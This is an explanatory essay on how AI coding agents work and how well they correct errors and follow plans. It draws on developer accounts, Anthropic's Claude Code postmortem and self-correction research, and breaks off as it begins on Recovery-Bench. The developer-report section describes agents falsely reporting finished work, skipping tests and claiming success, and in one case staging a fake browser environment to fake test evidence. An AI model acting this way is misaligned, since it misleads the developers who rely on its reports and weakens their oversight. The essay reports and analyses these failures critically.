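# How well AI coding agents correct their own errors and keep to a plan

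## How coding agents work

An AI coding agent carries out software tasks from instructions in ordinary language. A developer asks for a bug fix or a new feature, and the agent searches the project's files, edits them, runs commands and reports back. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Unlike a chatbot that writes code on request, these agents change the files directly and receive the results when the code runs.

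Developers often complain that coding agents fail to recover from their own mistakes, retry fixes that have already failed, depart from an agreed plan and need a person to keep correcting them. These problems have different causes, and some of the complaints may be exaggerated or out of date. Telling the problems apart requires some knowledge of an agent's parts.

### Model, harness and loop

The first part is the model, a large language model such as Claude or GPT. On its own, it can only take in and produce text. The second part is the harness, the conventional software that connects the model to files, to a terminal (where a developer types commands) and to the user. Strictly speaking, Claude Code and Codex are harnesses. Some research papers call the harness a "scaffold". According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the harness supplies the model with tools and manages the text that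 the model sees.

People use the word "agent" loosely. In *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, the developer Michael Lynch (2026) compares the model to a brain and the harness to a body, but uses "agent" to mean only the harness. More often, "coding agent" means the model and harness working together on a task, which is the more useful sense for judging how well the work turned out.

The model and harness work in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools, such as one for running commands. The model can either request a tool or write a message to the user, which ends the turn. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. One round of this loop is a step, and the full record of an agent's steps on a task is a trajectory.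 Nothing in the basic loop checks whether the final message is true, so a message saying that a bug is fixed ends the turn even if the bug is still there.

### One bug fix in six steps

Suppose that a hotel's booking program shows the wrong number of nights for any stay that crosses the end of a month. A developer asks the agent to fix this and to leave the pricing code alone. The run might go like this:

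1. The agent runs the project's tests, which are small programs that compare the code's answers with the right ones. Eleven pass and one fails. For a stay from 30 April to 2 May, the test expects 2 nights and the program returns −28. The output names the function responsible.
2. The agent opens the file and finds that the function subtracts one day of the month from the other: 2 minus 30.
3. The agent edits the function so that it subtracts the full dates.
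4. The agent runs the tests again. Now five fail, including four that passed before. In Python, the language of this program, subtracting two dates gives a duration ("2 days"), and the tests expect the plain number 2.
5. The agent edits the line again, so that the function returns the number of days in the duration.
6. The agent runs the tests a third time. All twelve pass, and the agent writes a short message describing the fix.

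Step 3 was an error, meaning a wrong step, whether or not the agent later corrects it. The run still succeeded. A failure is a run that ends without meeting the task's requirements, and this run would have failed if the agent had stopped after step 3 and announced that the bug was fixed. The same wrong edit can therefore add two steps to a run or lead to failure, depending on what the agent does next. A run can also fail without any errors, for instance when the agent works correctly but too slowly and runs out of time.

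### What the model can see

The context is the text available to the model when it chooses its next step. At step 1 of the hotel example, it holds the harness's built-in instructions, the tool descriptions, any standing instructions that the project keeps in a file, and the developer's request. By step 5, it also holds the first test results, the contents of the file, the faulty edit, and the five new failures, so the model can connect the failures with the edit.

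Plenty is missing from it. The model has no view of files that the agent has not opened, or of the booking page as a hotel guest sees it. What it has of the opened file is a copy from step 2, which goes stale if the developer changes the file in the meantime. (Claude Code adds a note to the context when that happens.)

Bolin explains that each request to the model in Codex stands alone, so the harness resends the growing history at every step. Every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text for a single request, and the model's reply counts towards it. An agent that takes hundreds of actions in one turn can fill it. Most of the text comes from the tools. AI Weekender's *How Coding Agents Actually Work Under the Hood* cites figures from the developers of OpenDev, an open-source coding agent, showing that file contents, command output and search results typically fill 70–80% of its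 context. The hotel repair would easily fit in any modern window, but a long session on a large project may not.

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) describes what researchers call context rot, in which models recall information in their context less accurately as the context grows, even before it is full. The decline is gradual and milder in some models than in others.

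When the context nears its limit, the harness replaces the earlier text with a summary, a step called compaction. In Claude Code, as Anthropic described it in 2025, the model writes the summary, with instructions to keep design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details and to drop redundant tool output. The agent then continues from the summary and the five files it used most recently. Early versions of Codex compacted only when the user typed a command. Codex now does it automatically past a set length, and part of the result is an encrypted item that the user cannot read.

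Any summary leaves out details, so whoever designs the compaction has to guess which ones will matter later. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost. In a longer version of the hotel job, the agent could lose the request to leave the pricing code alone.

### Where a plan lives

For bigger jobs, the developer and agent often agree on a plan first. Claude Code has a plan mode for this, in which the agent explores the project and proposes a plan without editing the source files. Once the developer approves the plan, it is usually stored in one of three places.

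The simplest place for a coding agent to keep its plan is the conversation. The plan is then one message among many, with more and more tool output after it, and it is compacted along with everything else.

Many harnesses also offer a task list. Codex gives the model a tool named update_plan for writing and revising one. Lynch describes a feature of about 1,500 lines that OpenCode, another harness, split into ten subtasks and then worked through one at a time. (He was annoyed that it did not do them in parallel.)

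The third place for a plan is a file on disk, such as a NOTES.md that the agent updates as it works. The file remains after compaction and after the session ends, which matters because each new Claude Code session starts without the earlier conversation. The harness does load the project's standing instructions from a file named CLAUDE.md. But a plan in a file affects the work only when its text is in the context.

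The plan is text that the model reads, wherever it is stored, and the basic loop never checks the next step against it. Harnesses do enforce some limits, mostly on which actions the agent may take without asking. They can also enforce the planning phase. AI Weekender points out that a model told to "plan only" may still change files if it has the tools to do so, and that the reliable method is to remove those tools until the plan is ready.

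### Three kinds of evidence

Evidence on how agents go wrong comes from developers' accounts, logs of real sessions and benchmark trajectories. Developers' accounts show which problems people run into and mind, but not how common those problems are. In Lynch's account, for example, an agent left to work overnight stopped after two minutes to ask what to name a branch. Session logs show what agents and developers did in ordinary work (Claude Code saves every message and action on the developer's machine), but they seldom include an independent check that the finished code was right. Benchmark trajectories come with such a check, and researchers can set many agents the same task, but the tasks are tidier than real work and usually involve no developer who could step in.

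Two benchmarks supply much of the third kind. *SWE-bench* (2023) consists of 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each began as a real issue, which is a bug report or request filed on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. Some hidden tests, which fail on the old code, should now pass, while others check that the change hasn't broken anything else. In 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that software engineers had checked by hand. SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark with the same design, has longer tasks.

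Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work, including compiling code, training models and configuring systems. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) likens each task to a timed exam. Each task has a written instruction, an isolated computer environment, a reference solution, a set of tests, and limits on time and memory. The agent works until it stops or runs out of time, and the tests then run on what it leaves behind. Version 2.0 had 89 tasks, and version 2.1 repaired 28 of them. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* has since moved to version 4.1, with 66 tasks, so findings from version 2.0 concern an older edition.

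A score on either benchmark depends on the model, the harness and the time limit, so a failed attempt doesn't necessarily show that the agent couldn't do the task. When Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents, with models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, more than half of the failed attempts on version 2.1 ran out of time. The share was 68% for agents using Claude Code and 18% for those using Google's Gemini CLI. An agent that timed out may have been repeating itself without making progress, or it may have needed only another ten minutes. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in Codex than in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own harness, and a much longer time limit closed that gap.

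Coding agents sometimes fail a benchmark task because the task itself is flawed. One Terminal-Bench task required the agent to leave every byte of a database file unchanged, but the instructions didn't mention this. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes similar problems in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its 2025 model o3 did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them.

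### How capable the agents are in late 2026

The best agents of late 2026 are very good at programming. In 2023, Claude 2, the strongest model in the original SWE-bench paper, solved 1.96% of the problems. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified and 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to developers' published figures compiled by R&D World (2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro in eight months.

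These scores are somewhat unreliable. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after finding that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the problems or their solutions from its training data. In July it estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken, and it stopped recommending that benchmark. Broken tasks can lower a score when overly strict tests reject correct solutions, and incomplete tests can raise it by accepting incorrect ones.

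I would not put the whole rise down to leaked answers, though.

The evaluation group METR uses a different set of tasks, some of them private, and rates each by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time. By May 2026, the strongest agents were reaching the limit of what these tasks could measure. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that month, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

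METR also cautions that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and that agents do worse on messier ones. *TerminalWorld* (2026) similarly argues that the tasks in terminal benchmarks often differ from developers' daily work. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (September 2026) uses private code licensed from real businesses to test agents on tasks such as billing, taxes and moving customers between systems. The top entry, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, resolved 38.8%. That figure is rough because there were only ten tasks, but agents had to find and follow a company's own rules in code that the model could not have seen in training, which public benchmarks mostly don't require.

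## What developers report, and how far the reports can be trusted

Christopher Meiklejohn is building Zabriskie, a social app for live music, mostly by directing a coding agent that runs Claude models. *Babysitting the Agent*, Meiklejohn's blog post from May 2026, describes what happens after almost every change. The agent reports that the work is done, then Meiklejohn tries the app and finds something that doesn't work. The agent fixes only that problem, and Meiklejohn finds another.

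The agent delivered a redesign of the app's festival pages. In testing, 543 automated tests passed and none failed, and the screenshots looked fine. On the live site, the banner was a solid black rectangle and the cards on the index page did not respond to clicks. Getting the redesign right took five more pull requests (proposed sets of changes), the first of which undid the original.

Meiklejohn's database of the agent's notable failures gained 22 entries in one week and 34 in the next. In 11 of the first week's entries and 16 of the second's, the agent had said that something worked when it did not. In those two weeks Meiklejohn also wrote 52 guardrails, many of them scripts that block one mistake, such as using a fixed colour that breaks the app's dark mode. Each script stopped the mistake that had prompted it, but false reports still made up about half of the entries.

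Sometimes an agent backs up a false report with false evidence. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (2026), by the programmer Dan Luu, describes a case from mid-2025. Luu asked Codex, running GPT-5 or GPT-5.1, to find the change that had introduced a bug in a user interface. Codex gave several answers that could not be right, then named a plausible change and said that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video, which showed the feature working before the change and failing after it, but Luu got a different result when trying the same thing by hand. Codex had built an artificial browser environment that staged the failure. Luu has since used agents more heavily, and now runs a system at work that turns customers' support tickets into proposed fixes. People review every fix, and so far they know of no false alarms.

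Another common complaint is that agents fix the symptom of a problem but not its cause. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, a diary on New York University's computer science site from February 2026, describes work on a Python program that analyses code in a special-purpose language. Its author worked about 15 hours a day, mainly with Claude Code and Claude Opus 4.5, and occasionally with Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The agents often failed to read the project's instruction file, or soon stopped following it. To tell variables from theorems, one agent kept adding crude text-matching rules, such as one that treated any word under three characters as a variable. When the author told it to remove all such rules, it left some in but reported that they were all gone.

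The most favourable account comes from iximiuz, the founder of iximiuz Labs, a site with tutorials and online practice machines. In January 2026 the founder added at least 50,000 lines to a working codebase of about 100,000, and Claude Code with Opus 4.5 wrote the great majority of the new lines. The agent was fastest when the founder already knew what to build and how. Reworking one catalogue page took a full day of back-and-forth, but the agent then applied the same design to five other catalogues in half an hour.

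In one of many failures, Claude Code wrote about 2,000 lines for a page where authors edit their profiles. The code worked but had a dozen or so flaws, including a security hole in the profile links. The founder had explicitly asked for a check that no two authors share a nickname. The agent could not add the check without first repairing old records, so it skipped the relevant tests and reported success. The founder then listed every flaw in one long prompt, and the agent fixed almost none of them properly. It did very well when given one flaw at a time, with instructions on what to do.

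Claude Code and Codex also gave up on storing encrypted files on Google's cloud service, though this turned out to be feasible. The next day the founder had Claude Code build a simpler version without encryption and then asked it to add the encryption, which took a few minor changes.

The developers disagree about whether the supervision is worth the effort. The diary's author estimates that the project would have taken about a month without agents. The founder of iximiuz Labs says the profile pages took two days with Claude Code and would have taken at least a week by hand. Meiklejohn thinks the festival redesign would have taken less effort to do alone. These comparisons are all estimates, since nobody did the same job both ways.

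### The Laurenzo analysis

In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed an issue on Claude Code's GitHub page saying that the tool had become worse since February. She included far more data than such complaints usually do. According to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, she wrote that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering", and that it ignored instructions and claimed to have finished work that it had not.

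The supporting analysis covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April. The logs came from Ben Vanik, who works with Laurenzo on open-source compilers, and Claude Opus 4.6 analysed them and wrote the text. Vanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026) gives the full analysis. The agents did demanding work, including work on graphics-chip drivers, and were meant to run for at least half an hour at a time without help.

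| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible reversals ("oh wait", "actually") per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

In the first period, the agent typically read the file it was about to change, looked up related files and tests, and then made a precise edit. Later it often edited straight away, and some of these edits broke the surrounding code or duplicated logic already in the file. The rate of interruptions kept rising, to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls in the last nine days.

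Vanik measured premature stopping with a stop hook, a script that the harness runs when the agent tries to end its turn. The script looked for phrases such as "good stopping point" and "should I continue", and sent the agent back to work when it found one. It fired 173 times in 17 days after 8 March, and never before then.

That zero is weak evidence because Vanik built the hook in response to the behaviour it catches, so the phrases may not have been counted before then. The totals are also inconsistent, as the five categories in the write-up add up to 149 and the daily counts add up to 176. The largest category consists of phrases like "not caused by my changes", which are sometimes true. Vanik's projects had a rule that such claims were always false, on the grounds that all tests passed before the agent started work.

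The file reads are better evidence because the logs recorded them whether or not anyone was annoyed, but the baseline is small. Based on the percentages, the first period had about 1,200 edits and the third about 15,000. Vanik also ran one to three sessions at once in February but five to ten or more in March, across ten projects, so the work and the supervision changed along with the agent's behaviour.

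Vanik's explanation was that the model had been thinking less. Claude's reasoning comes in blocks, and each block has a signature whose length closely correlates with the length of the reasoning. Judging by signature length, the typical block shrank from about 2,200 characters to about 720 by late February. Claude Code began hiding the reasoning from users in March, and the write-up treats the timing as evidence that this change was connected to the decline.

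### What Anthropic said

Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team, first replied that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, not how the model reasoned. He agreed that two other changes would have affected how much the model reasoned. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Anthropic had made "adaptive thinking" the default, which lets the model decide how long to reason. In early March it had lowered the default effort level from high to medium, though users could raise it to get more reasoning.

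Some users said they already had. Cherny read five transcripts from one of them and confirmed that every request had used high effort. Adaptive thinking had produced no reasoning on the turns where the agent made things up, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested switching adaptive thinking off, but the user tried this and still reported poor results.

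On 23 April Anthropic published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It traced the complaints to three changes in its products:

- **Lower effort.** From 4 March to 7 April, Claude Code used medium effort by default. High effort had sometimes kept users waiting so long that the program seemed frozen.
- **Lost reasoning.** From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour.
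- **A word limit.** From 16 to 20 April, the harness's built-in instructions told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls. On one evaluation this lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%.

All three were in the harness or its settings. Anthropic said its API was unaffected. In a post of the same title, the developer Simon Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" that the models did not cause.

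Many users were still angry about the weeks in between. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, describes customers who felt the company had blamed them for the problem, and some who had cancelled. Anthropic replied that it had documented the causes in full.

### How lost reasoning makes an agent repeat itself

The second fault shows how a harness can make a capable model look careless. With each request, the harness normally resends a history of the model's reasoning, its actions and their results, so the model has a record of why it made an earlier edit.

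Processing a long history takes a lot of computation, so Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy for a while. After an hour without activity, that copy has expired and the servers must process the whole history again. Anthropic's engineers meant to reduce this work by dropping old reasoning once, at that point. Because of the bug, the harness kept dropping it, so every later request included only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the reasoning behind the current work was lost too.

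In the hotel-booking repair, the agent might consider changing the tests to accept "2 days" instead of 2, then decide against it because another part of the program needs the plain number. Since the agent takes no action on the idea, the decision exists only in its reasoning. Once the harness deletes that reasoning, the context still holds the edits and test results, but no record that the agent rejected this option. The agent may then work through the same question again, which looks repetitive to the developer, or make the change it had ruled out, which looks forgetful.

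The bug also used up people's allowances faster than expected, probably because changing the history at every request made the stored copy useless. It got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle. But Willison had 11 such sessions open when the postmortem appeared, and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

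Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its own review tool. When given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't.

### What the postmortem leaves unexplained

The lower effort setting fits part of Laurenzo's complaint well. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, effort affects how many files Claude reads, how much it checks its work and how far it goes before coming back to the user. Less effort should therefore mean fewer reads per edit and more requests for permission, as Vanik saw in March. But an unsigned blog post, VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, quotes Laurenzo as saying that no combination of effort settings had removed the tendency to stop early and take the easiest path.

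The bug that caused the lost reasoning appeared on 26 March and the logs end on 1 April, so it can explain only the last week of the data. It may have contributed to the late rise in interruptions. The word limit began two weeks after the logs end, so it explains none of the findings.

The biggest gap in Anthropic's explanation is in February. Reads per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the following week, more than two weeks before the first of the three faults. The estimated length of the reasoning had also fallen by then. Cherny had said that adaptive thinking began on 9 February and had linked it to the drop in reasoning, but the postmortem doesn't mention it.

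The model also changed at about that time. The earliest sessions predate the release of Opus 4.6, so an older model must have produced them. The three faults that Anthropic found can fairly be blamed on the harness rather than the model, but that doesn't establish what happened to Vanik's sessions in February. A new model, a new way of allotting its reasoning and a different mix of work could each have contributed.

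Reads per edit fell from 21.8 in the last days of January to 6.3 a week later. This was larger than any later fall, and it happened during what Vanik calls the good period. It suggests that the mix of work mattered a good deal, since a project may need more reading when it starts. I trust the logs as a record of what the agent did, but much less as proof of why it did so.

A cleaner test would give the same tasks to the older and newer models, with adaptive thinking on and off. Users could no longer fully run this test with Opus 4.7, because adaptive thinking was the only way for that model to reason at length, according to the release notes quoted in Matthew Brunelle's *The Claude Coding Vibes Are Getting Worse*.

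AMD kept using Claude. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the company would embed it across its software development and engineering teams. The arrangement was part of a larger partnership in which Anthropic would use AMD's chips, so it is weak evidence about whether the problems had gone away.

### Model or harness?

A user sees the combined behaviour of the model and the harness, and usually can't tell which one caused a problem. When an agent forgets a decision, the model may be poor at using a long context, or the harness may have deleted the decision.

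Lynch puts most of the blame on the harness. As of October 2026, he thought models had kept improving while the programs around them "just stayed bad". His examples are mostly about managing work. Claude Code waits several minutes for tests to finish before it starts writing the message describing the change, though it could do both at once. An agent will use the most expensive model to search 50,000 lines of code for a simple pattern, when a cheaper one would do. When Lynch asked Codex with GPT-6 Astra to plan a feature, it gave him small design decisions in no useful order.

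Some evidence supports him. GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench depended heavily on the harness it ran in, at least under the standard time limit. Luu also found that checks around a model can matter as much as the model. Anthropic had sent the employer of one of Luu's acquaintances a batch of security reports from its Mythos model, and many were worthless. Luu, using a model that was probably somewhat weaker, had several independent agents re-check each suspected bug and got a steady stream of real bugs with no known false alarms.

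But the model and the harness can't be separated as neatly as Lynch suggests. The harness passes on the plan, but the model writes it. When an agent stopped for the night to ask Lynch what to name a branch, the model had written the question and the harness had accepted it as the end of the turn. A better model might have picked a name and carried on, and a harness with something like Vanik's stop hook might have prompted it to continue. Either would have fixed the problem, so the fault doesn't lie with only one of them.

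Comparisons can sometimes narrow down the cause. Anthropic removed one line from Claude Code's instructions and left the models unchanged, so the change in scores could be attributed to that line. When two products fail in the same way, as Claude Code and Codex did on the Google storage job, a bug in one harness is an unlikely cause. Max Bittker, who runs a company that builds training environments for AI models, told Luu that benchmarking had made him confident that Claude Opus models recover from confusing situations much better than Claude Sonnet models.

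Meiklejohn's log covers roughly the two weeks after Anthropic had fixed all three of the April faults described in its postmortem. False reports of success were still the most common failure, and they continued through four configurations of the model, including Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The April faults therefore can't be their main cause, though other features of the harness, the app, or the way Meiklejohn works could be.

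The servers that run the model are a third possible cause. Willison (2025) describes a faulty update to the server software that made Claude Opus 4.1 worse for some requests over 56.5 hours in August 2025, although neither the model nor Claude Code had changed.

### Reasons for doubt

People are more likely to write about an infuriating session than a dull, successful one. Meiklejohn's count comes from a log, so it doesn't depend on remembering how the week felt. But the log leaves out successes, so nobody can work out a failure rate from it. Twenty-two failures in a week would be much worse if the agent completed 40 jobs than if it completed 400.

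Impressions that an agent has got worse are even less reliable. Willison wrote in 2025 that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, and Luu's experiments show how easily people can fool themselves. Luu tested "caveman mode", a popular set of instructions that makes a model write tersely, by repeatedly having GPT-5.5 speed up the same piece of code. After two runs, caveman mode seemed to cut the cost by 69%, from $40.38 to $12.45, but after 50 runs the saving was 26%. Across more models and tasks, Luu found so little overall benefit that caveman mode didn't seem worth using. A developer who tries a new model only twice can be misled in much the same way.

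Agreement among developers doesn't settle whether a report is accurate. Luu and several colleagues and acquaintances have found that Claude Opus 4.8 invents bad explanations more often than GPT-5.5, but two benchmarks that seem to measure the same thing put Opus far ahead. Luu suspects that the benchmarks test a different kind of invention from the one that comes up in debugging, but hasn't run the experiments to check.

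The April episode shows the risk of dismissing users too quickly, though, because for several weeks their impressions were more accurate than Anthropic's tests. Anthropic began looking into the reports in early March and at first had trouble telling them apart from ordinary complaints. Neither its staff's own use of Claude Code nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems.

Outside measurements from the same period conflict. Nolan reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Another firm, Veracode, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of its test tasks, almost the same rate as the much older Opus 4.1 (51%), though Nolan presents the result as a sign of decline.

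Some of these reports may also reflect unusual work. Vanik was running dozens of agents on compilers and graphics drivers, which few people do, and the NYU diary concerns a language that probably appears little in models' training data. The other accounts involve more ordinary work. Meiklejohn was changing the look of some web pages, and the problem at iximiuz Labs arose in a form for editing an author's profile. Agents seem to do much better at some jobs than others, and copying an existing pattern is one of the easy ones. A developer who mostly does that kind of work may rarely see these problems.

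Poor instructions explain some of the failures. The diary's author admits neglecting Claude Code's more advanced features. At iximiuz Labs, requests usually went well when they named the technical solution, but went badly when they described only what the user should see. For example, Claude Code repeatedly failed to split a page component in two, then did it in minutes once the founder named the technique.

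Better instructions have limits, however. Vanik's instruction file ran to more than 5,000 words and banned abbreviated variable names, but the agent still used them. The nickname check and the removal of the text-matching rules were also explicit requirements. In each case the agent had the right instruction and failed to carry it out. If an agent works well only when someone has already solved the hard part of the problem, its need for that person is also a limitation, even if a tolerable one.

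The reports also predate the newest models. The diary and the iximiuz account describe Opus 4.5, the faked video Luu reported dates from 2025, and Meiklejohn's log stops at Opus 4.7. They can't show how often the same failures happen in December 2026, and some of those failures may already be rare.

Lynch's account is the most recent. When he first used a coding agent, in February 2025, he encountered frequent bugs, and the agent often declared tasks finished when it had barely started. By October 2026, his biggest complaint was that agents manage tasks badly. He was still losing a night's work to a question about a branch name, but he said the models wrote "pretty good software code". One developer's experience can't establish a trend, but it is what we would expect if the models' mistakes were declining faster than the need to supervise the agent.

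## Self-correction and what it requires

How much supervision a coding agent needs depends partly on how many of its own errors it can correct. Self-correction requires the agent to notice that something is wrong, diagnose the cause and repair it without help from a person.

In the hotel-booking job, the agent's first edit returned a duration ("2 days") instead of the number 2, and five tests failed. The agent noticed the problem, diagnosed it and repaired it, but it could have failed at any of these steps. If it had skipped the tests and announced that the bug was fixed, it would not have noticed the problem, though it could easily have made the repair. If it had decided that the five failing tests were out of date and changed them to expect "2 days", it would have noticed the problem but misdiagnosed it. If it had understood that it needed a number but taken the duration's seconds instead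 of its days, only the repair would have failed. Python stores a duration's days and leftover seconds separately, so the seconds value for a two-day duration is 0.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) separately measured how well three older models recognised and corrected their own errors on school maths problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong solutions but corrected 27%. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10%, yet it corrected 29% when asked to check its work and fix any errors. A model can evidently correct an answer that it wouldn't have recognised as wrong, probably by solving the problem again.

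### Reflection and outside signals

An agent can notice an error by rereading its own work or from outside evidence, such as a failing test or an error message. Researchers call correction by rereading alone "intrinsic" self-correction. The hotel repair wasn't intrinsic, since the failing tests prompted it.

Early results on intrinsic self-correction were poor. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds of review, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one. Earlier papers had reported gains, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so the model never had a chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-3.5's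 accuracy on the maths rose from 75.9% to 84.3% when it had that help. The models could not reliably tell on their own which answers needed changing.

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) found that GPT-4 was often bad at explaining why its code was wrong. When an experienced programmer wrote the explanation instead, 1.58 times as many repaired programs passed all their tests.

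Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are now trained on examples full of second thoughts. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 models without this training by planting the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. On average, the models corrected the mistake 64.5% less often when it was in their own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of that gap, so the models could correct their own mistakes but weren't doing so. However, the planted mistakes were often very simple. When Tsui presented real model errors as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%.

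Reasoning models don't necessarily make good use of reflection either. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight of them did on maths problems after first reaching an answer. More than 90% of the later reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually under 2% corrected a wrong answer. This method misses any error that a model corrects before its first answer, which may be where the training helps most. Even so, *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that reasoning models often start again without working out why the last attempt failed.

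By mid-2026, unaided review was usually worth doing, at least on some kinds of problem. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models and found the largest gains on logic puzzles whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Mistral Large went from 35% to 65% on these, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. Review changed at most 2.1% of the puzzle answers from right to wrong, compared with up to 13% on harder reasoning and knowledge questions. The study didn't cover code. Some properties of code, such as whether a function returns a number, are easy to check by reading, but it is much harder to judge whether the function does everything the user will need.

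### What current agents fail to notice

Current models are very good at finding a bug in a short program when told it has one. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, planted 610 one-line faults in solutions to programming puzzles. Agents using Sol 6.1, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 identified the faulty line 98.2–99.9% of the time without running the code. The original solutions were typically 8 to 19 lines long, and each came with an exact description of what it should do.

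In full-sized projects, locating a bug seems to be a smaller obstacle to repair than understanding its cause. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) gave three models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, suggestions from existing tools about where a bug might be. The suggestions lowered the repair rate in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 4.45 percentage points. Agents often reached the relevant code even when the suggestions were entirely wrong. But giving GPT-5.6 Luna a description of the bug's cause could improve its repairs more than giving it the correct location alone.

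Agents find it much harder to notice a problem that nobody has pointed out. For *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026), Patel, Liao and colleagues collected 212 cases in which developers changed an open-source project and later had to repair a defect the change had introduced. They gave agents only the original task and tested whether the agents' versions avoided the defect. Five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, completed the task and avoided the defect in 19.9% of cases on average. Given the developers' faulty code and a description of the defect, the same models fixed 91.2% of the defects.

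One task required a library to run a user's function before checking its result. Users often supplied a generator, a Python object whose values can be read only once, so the check used up the values before the library needed them. The developers later fixed this with a one-line change that all eleven models in the full study missed.

The gap between 19.9% and 91.2% somewhat exaggerates the problem. An agent had to complete the original task to count towards the lower figure, and these five models completed only about 75% of the original tasks. Among the tasks they completed, they avoided the defect roughly a quarter of the time. The benchmark shows that agents miss many defects they could fix. It can't show that they miss more than people do, because it consists entirely of defects that human developers and reviewers missed, typically for about three months.

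Asking the agents to review their finished work helped them notice more problems, but some of their changes broke things. After a review, Claude Opus 5's combined score, the share of cases in which it both avoided the defect and completed the task, rose from 24.5% to 35.9%, but its success on the original task alone fell from 77.8% to 68.4%. The 2023 models did worse, and their reviews generally spoiled more answers than they fixed. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol at the start to consider unstated edge cases worked better. Its combined score rose from 18.4% to 31.6%, and its success on the original tasks dropped by only 1.9 points. The same instruction made Claude Sonnet 5 worse on both measures.

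An agent may also miss problems because it doesn't know that anyone is relying on it to catch them. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had agents write programs that would run on their own, for jobs such as playing arcade games and compiling reports, and write checks on the assumptions behind those programs. The researchers then changed the environment so that the programs stopped working. In four of the five kinds of job, the checks that Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol wrote missed 52% to 89% of the failures.

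Cao and colleagues then called the agent back without saying what had changed. In the three kinds of job with reported counts, it repaired 161 of the 169 failures that had raised no alarm. When they told Codex in advance that only its own checks would call it back, the share of failures it missed fell from 69% to 6% in one game and from 95% to zero in the report job. Three open models still missed at least 84% after the same explanation, so clear instructions are not enough for every model.

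### Recovery-Bench

An agent that notices its error late also has to deal with the effects, such as a broken file, a half-installed program, or a context full of reasoning that led nowhere. *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), from Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, describes a test of how well agents do this. Letta had a weak model, gpt-4o-mini, attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench, then asked stronger models to continue from where the failed attempts ended.

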